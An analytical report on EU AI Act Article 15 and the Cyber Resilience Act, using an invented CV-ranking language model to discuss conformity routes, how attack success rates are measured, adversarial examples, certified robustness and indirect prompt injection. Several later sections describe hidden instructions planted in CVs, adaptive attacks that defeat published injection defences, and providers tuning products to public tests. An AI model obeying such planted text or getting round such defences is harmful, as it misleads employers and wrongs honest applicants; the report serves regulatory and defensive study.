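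Network management software could face stricter assessment rules under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) than under the AI Act. If it contains an AI safety component for critical digital infrastructure, it is high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act, which would let the provider assess it alone. The CRA puts network management systems in the lower of two classes of important products, and the manufacturer can avoid an outside assessor only by fully applying harmonised standards, common specifications or a suitable certification scheme. Products in the upper class always need outside assessment, and the EU can require a cybersecurity certificate for critical products.

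According to Orrick, the Commission's guidance classifies a product only by its core functionality. The CV ranker's core functionality is ranking applicants, so including a login page does not make it an important product. The company would therefore face no more outside scrutiny under the CRA route than under prEN 18282.

### A declaration that does not mention attacks on the model

Annex I of the CRA does not list data poisoning, model poisoning or adversarial examples, but some of its general requirements cover part of the problem. The duty to protect data against unauthorised changes applies when an intruder alters recorded hiring outcomes. It fits less well when an applicant hides text in her CV, because the company invited her to submit a CV and she has changed nothing else in the system.

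The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities might cover her case, since this weakness of language models is well known. But read strictly, the ban could keep off the market every language model that reads strangers' documents, which the legislators probably did not intend.

If the company's CRA file deals thoroughly with passwords, packages and updates, but neither it nor the declaration mentions attacks on the model, does the ranker comply with Article 15(5)?

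There is a reasonable argument that it does. An EU declaration of conformity is a short document that identifies the product, the manufacturer, the law and any standards used, and nobody expects it to list attacks. Annex I already requires security appropriate to the risks, which can include attacks on models without naming them. Only recitals call for the CRA risk assessment to consider such attacks, and a recital cannot add a condition to Article 12. Article 42(3) also grants compliance with the cybersecurity requirements without an express limit. If a provider had to prove each element of Article 15(5) separately, the route would save it very little work.

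The argument against is that the third condition in Article 12(1) would have no purpose if meeting Annex I, which the first two conditions require, were enough. Courts usually avoid readings that make part of a law pointless. The level of security that Article 15 requires includes, where appropriate, measures against poisoning, adversarial examples and the other items on its list, so a declaration has to demonstrate that level too.

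The recitals support this stricter reading. Recital 51 of the CRA, recital 77 of the AI Act and recital 19 of the Omnibus all limit the benefit to requirements that the CRA declaration covers or demonstrates. They also refer to "parts" of a declaration, which implies that a declaration can cover only part of Article 15. On this reading, the company could use its file to prove that it had secured its passwords and packages, but it would have to prove separately that it had protected the model. If the interplay between the laws is unchanged, Article 42(3) cannot have removed this limit.

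No court has decided the point, but the stricter reading fits the text better. The more lenient reading is correct that a declaration need not name every attack. The company would be safest stating in its declaration that the ranker achieves the level of cybersecurity required by Article 15, and supporting this with a risk assessment that covers planted hiring outcomes, a tampered base model and hidden instructions. A declaration that refers only to the CRA would probably fail the third condition. If the company claimed the Article 15 level but its assessment did not cover the model, an authority could ask for the basis of the claim.

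This makes the route less valuable. The provider avoids a second procedure and some paperwork, but it still has to do the AI-specific work, and Annex I contains no method for that. The provider would have to find one elsewhere, most obviously in prEN 18282.

### Providers who cannot use the route

The CRA excludes some products altogether, including medical devices, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *CRA Countdown* (2026). The maker of an AI system that reads X-rays therefore cannot rely on Article 42(3), although Article 15 is due to apply to the system from August 2028 unless the Commission limits it.

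Vehicles under the EU's type-approval rules are also outside the CRA, but this matters less because Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply to them directly. The Act leaves their detailed requirements to vehicle law.

More providers are likely to lose the route because they offer their AI as an online service. In March 2026 the European Commission published a draft of its *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026). One passage referred to making software available "for download or remote access", which could suggest that software used through a browser counts as a product. According to Orrick, the final version says that to count as a product, software must be received by the user, who must be able to operate it on their own side, so software that runs remotely normally falls outside the CRA.

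The company can use this route if employers install the whole CV ranker, but probably not if recruiters log in through a browser and the company runs everything on its own servers. It may also be able to use the route if employers install a program that sends CVs to the company's servers for scoring. The CRA covers remote data processing if the manufacturer developed it, or had it developed under its responsibility, and the product could not perform one of its functions without that processing.

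The company could thus run the same model on the same servers in two versions of its service but be able to use the CRA route for only one, even though applicants face the same risk in both. If a provider rents a standard model from another company, it may not count as having developed that model or as being responsible for its development. The most vulnerable part of the system could then lie outside the product that the CRA declaration covers.

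Organisations that build AI for their own use cannot rely on this route either. Under the AI Act, a bank that develops a credit-scoring system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider. But the CRA applies only to products supplied on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, and the bank does not supply its system to anyone else.

### A gap of nine days

Article 15 starts to apply to Annex III systems on 2 December 2027, but the CRA's main obligations do not apply until 11 December. Manufacturers have had to report certain vulnerabilities and incidents under the CRA since September 2026, but reporting alone does not produce a declaration of conformity.

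The gap can matter for longer than nine days because whether each law applies depends on when a product first reached the market. Orrick reports that, under the guidance, later downloads of the same software version do not count as placing it on the market again. An update counts only if it is a substantial modification. The dates below are for a version of the ranker that private employers install.

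| First supplied in the EU | Article 15 of the AI Act | Main CRA obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2 December 2027 | Apply only after a significant change in design | Apply only after a substantial modification |
| 2 to 10 December 2027 | Apply | Apply only after a substantial modification |
| From 11 December 2027 | Apply | Apply |

A version launched on 5 December could therefore be subject to Article 15 for years without being subject to the CRA's main obligations. Article 42(3) would already apply, but it requires a declaration issued under the CRA, and it is unclear whether a manufacturer can validly issue one before those obligations begin. The company can avoid this uncertainty by waiting a few days to launch, or by proving compliance with Article 15 directly. Annex I systems do not have this problem, because their AI Act requirements start in August 2028.

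### Guidance and standards so far

The Commission published its final CRA guidance on 27 July 2026. It contains 67 practical examples and covers topics including scope, support periods and risk assessment. The Commission acknowledges that the guidance is not binding, and it doesn't settle what a CRA declaration must cover for a high-risk AI system. The March draft left the question of how the CRA interacts with the AI Act to possible later guidance, and Orrick reports that the final version does too.

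Work on separate guidance began in late 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission to clarify AI Act interplay with cyber rules* that the Commission planned a first meeting on 26 November between members of the CRA expert group and national AI authorities. The participants' first questions concerned scope, overlapping security duties, definitions, conformity assessment and reporting, according to MLex's *EU AI, cyber resilience parties compile initial list of questions*.

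The Commission had draft questions and answers by May 2026, and experts could comment on them until 3 June. The minutes of the June meeting give the end of 2026 as a tentative target for adoption. There was no sign of a published version in early December. The answers will not bind a court, but they should show which reading of Article 12 the Commission prefers.

Standards are also at an early stage. The first CRA standard, published on 18 November 2026, sets out generic principles for managing cybersecurity from design to the end of a product's life. More than 30 others are in preparation, and the European Commission expects the more specific ones to set detailed requirements for individual product types. A manufacturer of the CV ranker could use the generic principles to organise its work, but it would still have to decide how to test for a poisoned base model.

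Under the CRA, as under the AI Act, a standard creates a presumption of conformity only once the Official Journal has cited it. The Journal had cited no standards for the CRA by 27 July 2026, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) on cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent site on the law. In June the Commission was also preparing a second request for standards, because the first left gaps for products outside the important and critical categories, such as the CV ranker.

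The European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* of 7 July 2026 supports the general idea of using existing security law. Its summary warns that attackers can use AI to find weaknesses and automate attacks, and promises to promote CRA implementation. The Commission also plans a secure platform where organisations in critical sectors such as health and finance can test AI before using it. These measures might help providers find weaknesses, but the summary does not address what counts as proof under Article 15.

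### Security certification

Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a provider can also show compliance by obtaining a certificate or statement of conformity from a scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, if the Official Journal has published the scheme's reference. Authorities then presume that the system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but only as far as the certificate or statement covers them.

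The EU's first such scheme, the EUCC, uses the Common Criteria, an international method in which an evaluator tests an IT product against a written set of security claims. If those claims cover access control and encryption but leave out hidden instructions in CVs, the certificate is no evidence that the ranker resists them. The same is true of a CRA declaration that does not mention the model.

The Commission also intends to let an EUCC certificate create a presumption of conformity under the CRA. According to the June minutes, it was still refining the conditions, and a draft legal act was to follow. A manufacturer might then use the certificate to support its CRA declaration, and the declaration to support its claim under Article 15. Some of the experts asked what would happen if the certificate were withdrawn. Withdrawal could weaken a provider's proof under both laws if it had relied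 on the certificate in this way.

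## The case for measurable levels of resilience

A certificate, a declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act and a file organised according to prEN 18282 can all show what the recruitment company did to protect its CV ranker, but none has to show how often attacks on the ranker still succeed. Supporters of measurable levels think compliance should depend on that figure. They want standards or official guidelines to specify which attacks a provider must test against, how it must run the tests and what result is good enough for each kind of use.

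Without a measurable level of resilience to meet, a company that measures a 3 per cent success rate for attacks using hidden instructions cannot tell whether it may sell its product. It might spend another year on defences it does not need, while a less cautious competitor goes to market with a much higher rate. An authority that wants to stop the competitor has to rebut the competitor's own risk assessment and prove that the higher rate is inappropriate.

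The Act already partly provides for measurable levels, since Articles 9 and 13 require each provider to set its own thresholds and state the level it tested for. But providers of the same kind of product need not choose comparable thresholds.

Much of the rest of the Act is about procedure. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, split Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements and had four raters sort them. Only 27 directly addressed a risk specific to AI, and six of those were in Article 15. Another 40 were about running a process and 20 about producing documents. The exact counts are uncertain, because all four raters were AI specialists from one institution and agreed least on which requirements were AI-specific. Still, Article 15 is one of the few places where the Act regulates how the product behaves, so a vague level of resilience there does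 more harm than vagueness would elsewhere.

The gap also appears when researchers try to turn the Act into checks. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists seven checks for technical robustness and safety under Article 15, including stress tests and monitoring for changes in the incoming data. The only one aimed at attackers is red teaming, and the assessor examines whether the provider did any, so a ranker that failed every red-team test could still pass.

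### The disputed words in Article 15

Nolte and colleagues offer the fullest legal criticism, comparing the wording of Article 15 with how machine learning researchers measure the properties it requires. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to faults. They read paragraph 1 as the general principle and paragraph 4 as its content, so for faults, "appropriate" means "as resilient as possible." Paragraph 5, which covers attacks, has no such phrase, and they conclude that the Act is stricter about accidents than about attacks. They reason that a provider largely controls the errors in its own system but doesn't control attackers.

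This is a fair reading of the words, though the practical difference may be small. Neither phrase defines when a provider may stop making improvements. "As possible" could mean until no further improvement is technically possible, or until the next one costs too much. As Nolte and colleagues also note, Articles 8 and 9 bring in the state of the art, a balance with other requirements and an acceptable residual risk. These factors soften the stricter phrase into a compromise and make the looser one more demanding as defences improve.

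The EU's Cybersecurity Act counts both accidents and attacks as cyber threats, while Article 15(5) of the AI Act covers only attacks. This causes trouble because providers are supposed to use the two laws together, even though "cybersecurity" has a different meaning in each. A certificate under the Cybersecurity Act can support a claim of compliance with Article 15(5).

Another difficulty is that the Act regulates systems, whereas most research tests models. The recruitment company's system also includes an upload form, a PDF reader, a step that strips out invisible text and the screen on which recruiters see the ranking. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring providers to assess each component and then combine the results. They give no formula for doing so, and simply multiplying the failure rates can mislead. Suppose the stripping step removes 90 per cent of hidden instructions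 and the model, tested separately, ignores 70 per cent. If the two defences fail independently, 3 per cent get through (0.1 × 0.3). But the instructions that survive stripping may be the ones that look most like ordinary CV text, and the model may obey those more often. If it obeys 80 per cent of them, 8 per cent get through, which only a test of the whole system would reveal.

Paragraph 1 also requires systems to perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle. Researchers often measure consistency as variance, the spread of a score around its average over time. Some variance is unavoidable, and the Act doesn't indicate how much is acceptable. Low variance would be a poor target by itself, because a ranker would still be consistent if hidden instructions fooled it 20 per cent of the time every month. The meaning of "lifecycle" is also unclear. It may include design and development, or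 it may mean the same as "lifetime", a word the Act uses elsewhere, which could cover only the years in operation.

"Model flaws", the last item on the list in paragraph 5, has no established meaning in machine learning. In ordinary software a flaw is usually a bug, but data poisoning and adversarial examples work even on models that have no bugs. Nolte and colleagues suggest reading the term as flaws that let someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. This reading makes sense of the list, but the Act doesn't define "AI-specific vulnerability" either.

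One proposed test for AI-specific vulnerabilities is a thought experiment in which a non-AI model, such as hand-written scoring rules, replaces the AI model. If the vulnerability disappears, it is AI-specific.

The flaw in the PDF package is easy to classify. It is an ordinary vulnerability because an intruder could still use it to rewrite the scores if hand-written rules replaced the model.

Hidden text in a CV is harder to classify. If the text is an instruction to rank the applicant first, replacing the model with hand-written rules that count qualifications removes the vulnerability, so it is AI-specific. If the text instead lists skills the applicant doesn't have, the rules would count them as readily as the model does, so by this test the vulnerability is ordinary. Yet the text is equally invisible in both cases, and stripping hidden text from the CV would stop both attacks.

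The distinction has legal effects because the duty to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks is tied to AI-specific vulnerabilities, and prEN 18282 leaves conventional security out of scope. The test works well when the weakness is clearly inside or outside the model. In less clear cases, the answer can depend on which replacement one imagines, and a provider would do better to cover both versions of the attack than to argue about how to classify it.

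The last of these disputes is about organisational measures, such as staff training or a rule that two people must approve any change to a recorded hiring outcome. Paragraph 4 requires "technical and organisational measures" for robustness. Paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions, although other EU laws with security duties, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, require both. Nolte and colleagues leave open whether paragraph 5 implicitly includes organisational measures. They think the gap matters less because Article 26 requires deployers to take such measures so that they use the system according to its instructions.

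That helps with the employer's recruiters but not with the provider's own staff. It also affects what a test should cover. If recruiters read a sample of low-ranked CVs and catch some of the damage, the software and its users together will perform better than the software alone, and a provider could report either figure.

### Who counts as an attacker

Paragraph 5 is about attempts by "unauthorised third parties", another term the Act does not define. An applicant who hides an instruction in her CV is almost certainly one. The employer invited her to upload a CV describing herself, but nobody gave her permission to change how the system scores people. If the term covered only intruders without access, paragraph 5 would also miss most adversarial examples, which it lists by name and which usually arrive through the normal input.

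Rewording a CV until it scores well is harder to classify as an attack. People have always written CVs to please the reader, and few employers would call it an attack if an applicant described real skills in words that the model scores highly. One possible test is whether a recruiter who could see everything in the file would accept what raised the score as a reason to rank the applicant higher. This test would allow applicants to choose high-scoring words for real skills but not to hide instructions in the file.

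A job applicant may not know that her CV contains hidden text, for instance if it came with a template she downloaded from a website. The word "attempts" suggests intent, so this failure might belong under paragraph 4. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) treats any input that may lead to unintended output as an attack, because motives are often ambiguous. Reading the Act this way would erase the line between robustness and cybersecurity, but the approach is the sensible choice for testing because the file has the same effect whatever the sender intended.

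The deployer's own employee is the most doubtful case of an "unauthorised third party". Suppose a recruiter wants a friend to get the job and adds a hidden instruction to the friend's CV before uploading it. If "third party" means anyone other than the provider and the deployer, he may not be one, because he works for the deployer. But he is acting for himself and against his employer's interests, and his account, though valid, doesn't authorise him to manipulate the ranking. There is no official guidance on this. Treating him as an unauthorised third party fits the Act's purpose better, because insiders often have the best access to the system and the other applicants lose just as much as they would if an outsider had done it.

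The provider has to consider a recruiter who favours a friend, whether or not paragraph 5 covers him. Article 9 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, describes as a question of what a reasonable provider ought to predict about the people who use its system. Such favouritism is easy to predict. But Teichmann lists warnings in the instructions among the possible answers to misuse, next to design safeguards and limits on use. If paragraph 5 doesn't cover the recruiter, the provider might therefore settle for a warning where it would otherwise need a way to detect him.

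If the employer itself manipulates the ranker, say to keep out older applicants, paragraph 5 hardly applies, because the employer is the deployer and not a third party to its own system. The provider would have to treat this as foreseeable misuse, and the employer would have to answer for it under discrimination law.

### Robustness of what, and to what

Even after defining the attacker, testers need to define what they are testing. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues argue in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) that no system is robust in general. Testers have to decide which part of its performance should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which disturbances it should withstand ("robustness to what"). The answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model. The paper uses "robustness" as machine learning research does, to include resistance to deliberate attacks, so the argument applies to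 paragraph 5 as well as paragraph 4.

Two studies tested AI that detects disease in medical images, both using the same general type of neural network. In the kidney cancer study, researchers attacked the model with six methods, each at three strengths. In the tuberculosis study, they trained the model on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and then tested it on American ones, with no attacker involved. Both studies compared the model's performance before and after the attacks or the change of data. But a good result on American X-rays is not evidence that a model resists attacks, nor is resistance to attacks evidence that it will perform well on X-rays from another country.

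The CV ranker should probably keep its shortlist stable rather than its scores. If the cutoff is 60 points, a two-point drop makes no difference to an applicant who scored 75, but an applicant who scored 61 loses the interview. The disturbances would include hidden instructions and false hiring outcomes, as well as ordinary problems such as bad scans.

Tamponi and colleagues want layered standards. A general standard would set shared principles and terms, and a standard for each domain would list the relevant disturbances and guide providers to suitable tests. The standards bodies would also keep a repository of recommended methods and benchmarks, to which providers could propose additions. None of this requires a change in the law, because the Commission's standardisation request already allows domain-specific specifications.

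The proposal would address the complaint that one limit cannot suit both a CV ranker and a border-control system, but it leaves open who would set the limit for each. New methods in the repository would be only informative until an official update, so a provider that used the newest test would gain no presumption of conformity from it. Those updates could be slow, since the standards bodies have already been slow with the general layer.

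### How testers measure resilience

Testers commonly run the system on both clean and attacked inputs and compare its accuracy. For the ranker, accuracy could be the share of CVs on which its shortlist matches that of a panel of experienced recruiters. If the two match on 90 per cent of clean CVs and 84 per cent of attacked ones, the attack lowers accuracy by 6 percentage points.

A smaller gap between performance on clean and attacked inputs normally means better robustness, but a bad product can also have a small gap. A ranker that agrees with the panel on 60 per cent of clean CVs and 58 per cent of attacked ones has a gap of only 2 points but performs poorly on both, so buyers and authorities need both figures.

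The choice of metric also matters, as Nolte and colleagues point out, because the same model can look more robust under one metric than another. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 10 interviews and one who cheats displaces a good candidate. The ranker has misplaced two CVs out of 1,000, so its accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points, but one in ten interviews has gone to the wrong person.

The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, is often more useful for security. Testers have to define that aim. If it is to reach the shortlist, they should start only from CVs that the ranker would otherwise reject. CVs that were already on the shortlist would distort the rate, whether testers counted them as successes or failures.

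They must also decide what the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the testers can see the model's parameters and calculate which changes will work best. In a black-box test, they can only send inputs and observe the results. A real applicant usually learns only whether she got an interview. But someone with a recruiter's trial account might see every score and adjust the CV after each try, and anyone can practise on the public base model. A success rate therefore means little unless the provider states what the testers knew, how many tries they had and how long they worked.

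### An invented test with 500 CVs

Suppose the company adds a hidden instruction to each of 500 CVs that the ranker had rejected. Fifteen of them then reach the shortlist, a success rate of 3 per cent.

Another 500 CVs would give a slightly different count, so the company should also report a range. The Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.8 to 4.9 per cent. Over many such tests, about 95 per cent of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate.

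A larger test gives a narrower interval. Six successes in 200 attempts is also 3 per cent, but the interval is then about 1.4 to 6.4 per cent. If the law set a limit of 7 per cent, the larger test would support a claim that the ranker meets it, but the smaller one would not. A limit therefore needs a rule about the interval, because otherwise a provider could run small tests and hope for a lucky result.

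A low success rate can also add up over repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 3 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 per cent. At the two ends of the interval, it would be roughly 30 and 63 per cent. An employer with 20 cheating applicants would therefore face almost even odds that at least one gets through.

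A test in which no attack succeeds doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no success in 300 attempts would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. So 300 failed attempts show only that the rate is below about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. To lower that limit to 0.1 per cent, the company would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

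### Why attackers break the statistics

These calculations assume that each attempt is an independent draw from the same pool of manipulated CVs, but people who want an interview don't choose their manipulations at random.

Suppose the testers used 25 hidden phrases in 20 CVs each, and all 15 successes came from one phrase. The average is still 3 per cent, but that phrase worked in 15 of 20 attempts, or 75 per cent. An attacker who finds it has no reason to use the other 24, and might find an untested phrase that works even more often. The interval of 1.8 to 4.9 per cent is also far too narrow, because the testers tried only 25 different phrases across the 500 CVs.

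An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, also learns from failure, but the 46 per cent figure is calculated as if the twentieth attempt were no more likely to succeed than the first. An attacker can practise on the base model at home, fail a thousand times without any employer noticing, and then submit only the version that worked. Dependence between attempts can also lower the attacker's chances. If the ranker always gives the same file the same score, sending one failed CV 20 times gains nothing.

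The 3 per cent therefore reflects what these testers achieved with these phrases, and a more skilled or patient attacker may do much better. The company could make the result more informative by reporting the success rate of the best phrase, confirmed on fresh CVs, and the hours or attempts it took to find it. An authority could compare those figures between products, though they would still depend on the testers' skill.

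### Limits that age and tests that providers learn

Opponents of fixed limits can use these difficulties to argue that a number in a standard would give false comfort, because attackers change their methods. A limit of 5 per cent against the attack phrases of 2026 may mean little in 2028. Among supporters of clearer rules, Nolte and colleagues accept that standards can struggle to keep up with the technology, and Tamponi and colleagues warn that benchmarks may become obsolete within months.

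Teichmann defends the open wording because it lets the required level of resilience rise and the acceptable residual risk shrink as the state of the art advances, without any amendment to the law. He compares this to a principle from safety engineering, under which a company must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The open wording also suits harms such as discrimination, for which the Act has no numerical limits.

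Somebody still has to establish what the state of the art is. Teichmann expects harmonised standards to do much of this, but the cybersecurity standard is only a draft. Until it is final, the recruitment company has to judge for itself what its competitors do, and most of them don't publish their defences.

Providers may also tune their products to the test. If the 25 phrases are public, a provider can train the ranker to ignore them and report a rate of zero, even though a different phrase would work as well as before. Nolte and colleagues mention the related possibility of "robustness hacking", by analogy with developers who pick the metric that makes a model look fairest. The ranker could also reject every CV with unusual formatting, which would make it very resistant to hidden text but exclude honest applicants who used an odd template. Researchers disagree about whether better resistance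 has to reduce accuracy on clean inputs, so a test should always measure both.

These are good objections to a single number that stays in force for years. They are weaker against a common method of testing and reporting, under which every provider of a CV ranker would report the same details of the attacker, the sample, the best attack found, and the accuracy on clean and attacked CVs. An authority could then see that one product is at 3 per cent and another at 20, even without a set limit, and limits for each sector could follow once there were enough figures to compare. Secret test phrases that change regularly would make it harder to tune products to the test, but an independent body would have to hold them, and under internal control no outside body examines the ranker before sale.

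### Guidelines and benchmarks still to come

The Commission has yet to issue the guidelines that Article 96(1)(a) requires on Articles 8 to 15 and on the supply chain rules in Article 25. These would be the obvious place to explain "appropriate", "consistently" and "unauthorised third parties". There was no sign of a draft in early December 2026. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers will come later.

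The Commission has made more progress on other subjects. Its overview of the Act shows that it has published guidelines on prohibited practices and on the definition of an AI system, and the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the transparency guidelines are also out. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the target for adopting the high-risk classification guidelines.

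| Subject of the guidelines | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Requirements in Articles 8 to 15 and duties in Article 25 | No sign of a draft |
| Which systems are high-risk | Draft of May 2026; consultation closed |
| What counts as a substantial modification | No sign of a final version |
| How the Act relates to Annex I product laws and other EU law | No sign of a final version; separate questions and answers on the Cyber Resilience Act in preparation |
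| Transparency duties in Article 50 | Published |
| Prohibited practices | Published |
| Definition of an AI system | Published |

There is no sign of official benchmarks for cybersecurity either. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks but sets no deadline. It names accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity, which would have to count among the "other relevant performance metrics". Tamponi and colleagues note that the Act also does not specify what makes a benchmark appropriate or who should create or maintain it.

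Researchers have built some benchmarks themselves. RobustBench, for example, compares how well models withstand adversarial examples. But it tests only models, so its results would not reflect any protection the recruitment company gained by stripping invisible text out of a CV before its model reads it.

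## Whether manipulated inputs can be stopped

The recruitment company has to accept CVs from strangers, so its defences must work against attacks contained in those CVs. The three views of compliance make different assumptions about these defences. Relying on AI-specific controls makes sense only if some controls make attacks much harder. Otherwise a provider could meet every requirement in prEN 18282 and still sell a ranker that anyone can fool. Relying on general product security assumes that ordinary techniques, such as restricting what a program may do, also work against a misleading CV. Relying on measured levels assumes that the success rate of attacks in testing reasonably predicts their success rate after release.

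How well these assumptions hold depends on the type of model. Researchers have studied attacks on image classifiers for more than a decade and can state exactly what a defence protects against. They cannot be as exact about defences for language models, because an attacker can write anything.

### How small changes mislead a classifier

Consider a system that diagnoses disease from chest X-rays. To the model, an image is a long list of brightness values, x, with a correct diagnosis, y. Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to reduce the loss L, a number that is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and looks for a change to the image, δ, that makes the loss as high as possible:

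max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f_θ is the model, and the condition means that no brightness value may change by more than ε. A common choice is ε = 8/255, a change of 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, which people hardly notice.

Such small changes work because they add up. Suppose the model behaves roughly like a weighted sum of 10,000 values for images close to this one, with each weight either plus or minus 0.01. An attacker who moves each value by 0.03 in whichever direction helps the attack shifts the sum by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically shifts the sum by about 0.03, a hundredth as much. A system can therefore cope well with the faults covered by Article 15(4) and still fail against the attacks covered by Article 15(5).

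An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate which way to change each input value to raise the loss, make a small change in that direction, bring the result back within the limit on total change, and repeat. An attacker without the parameters can often develop the attack on a similar model, because many adversarial examples work on more than one model.

A single ε makes little sense for records such as loan applications. An applicant can't change her age, but she can open another bank account or overstate her income. Before testing, the provider has to decide which fields an attacker could change and by how much.

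### Training against the attack

The best-established defence for classifiers is adversarial training, which puts the attacker's problem inside the training problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

For each training image, the inner step searches for the most damaging change allowed. The outer step then adjusts the parameters so the model does better on the changed images. If the search takes ten iterations, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

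The search for attacks has to happen during training. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that models trained on a fixed stock of weak attacks quickly fail against new ones. Even searching during training has protected models only against the kinds of attack used in the search, so a model trained against small brightness changes may still fail when someone puts a sticker on the image.

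It also reduces accuracy, because the model has to give up patterns that help it classify clean images but that an attacker can easily reverse. On RobustBench's test of small photographs in ten categories, with ε = 8/255, an entry that set the record in 2024 classified about 75 per cent of attacked images correctly and about 94 per cent of clean ones. The best ordinary models exceed 99 per cent on clean images. Article 15 requires accuracy as well as security, and a hospital might reasonably refuse to misdiagnose five more patients in a hundred to guard against an attack that may never happen.

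### What a certified radius guarantees

Adversarial training gives a test result that a better attack may later overturn. Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every value, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer. If p is above one half, no change smaller than the following radius can alter the system's answer:

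R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. The guarantee holds because a small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so only a limited share of them can get a different answer.

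More noise can increase or reduce the radius. Doubling σ to 1 would double it if p stayed at 0.9, but noisier images are harder to classify. If p fell to 0.7, the radius would shrink to about 0.52.

The guarantee also covers only changes up to a certain size. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of size 0.64 spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image moves each value by less than half a brightness step, whereas the RobustBench test allows each to move by eight steps. The certificate doesn't cover larger changes, which usually include rotating or cropping the image. It also doesn't show that the answer is right, since a wrong diagnosis can be just as stable. And because the system estimates p from a sample of noisy copies, the certificate itself has a small chance of being wrong.

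A provider could still state such a radius in its instructions for use, and an authority could check it, which makes this the best case for measurable levels. The method doesn't carry over well to CVs, because nobody can add bell-curve noise to a word. Versions for text exist, but they certify robustness only against small edits, not against a whole hidden paragraph.

### How applicants manipulate language models

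The CV ranker's model receives one continuous text containing the company's standing instructions, the job description and the CV. People can see where the instructions end and the CV begins, but nothing in the model enforces that boundary. An instruction hidden in a CV is an indirect prompt injection. In a direct prompt injection, the user types the instruction, as an applicant might when chatting with a screening bot.

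Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, tested language models on 150 pairs of real job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles. They added hidden instructions, hidden keywords, invented work experience or false changes to the job requirements, and counted an attack as successful if the candidate's rating rose on a three-step scale. Attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded about 95 per cent of the time with minimal reasoning, but only about 17 to 26 per cent with high reasoning, depending on where the text was hidden. Because any rise counted, some of these successes may be ordinary variation in the ratings. A provider that lowers the reasoning setting to save money may therefore make its product much easier to attack.

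Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment software company hireEZ and found hidden manipulation in 2,030, about 1 per cent. In the data set covering the longest period, the share of manipulated CVs was between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent until 2023, rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024 and fell to 0.67 per cent in late 2025.

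More than 90 per cent of the manipulated CVs contained no instructions. Applicants had hidden lists of skills or invented experience, a trick some were already using against keyword searches in 2019. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still count those skills, because they look like normal CV content.

### Filters, fences and extra training

Defences inside or directly in front of the model try to detect attacks or train the model to ignore them. They often do well against a fixed list of attacks, but an adaptive attacker changes the attack until it works. Nasr and colleagues tuned attacks to twelve published defences and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with a weaker attacker who didn't know which defence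 was in use and saw only whether each attempt had worked. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) covers Progent, a program outside the model that restricts which actions the model can take.

| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the untrusted text or repeat the task | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
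| MetaSecAlign | Extra training against attacks | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard | Filter that looks for injected instructions | 0% | 28% | Ma and colleagues |
| Progent | Limits on actions, outside the model | 4.2% | 2.6% | *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* |

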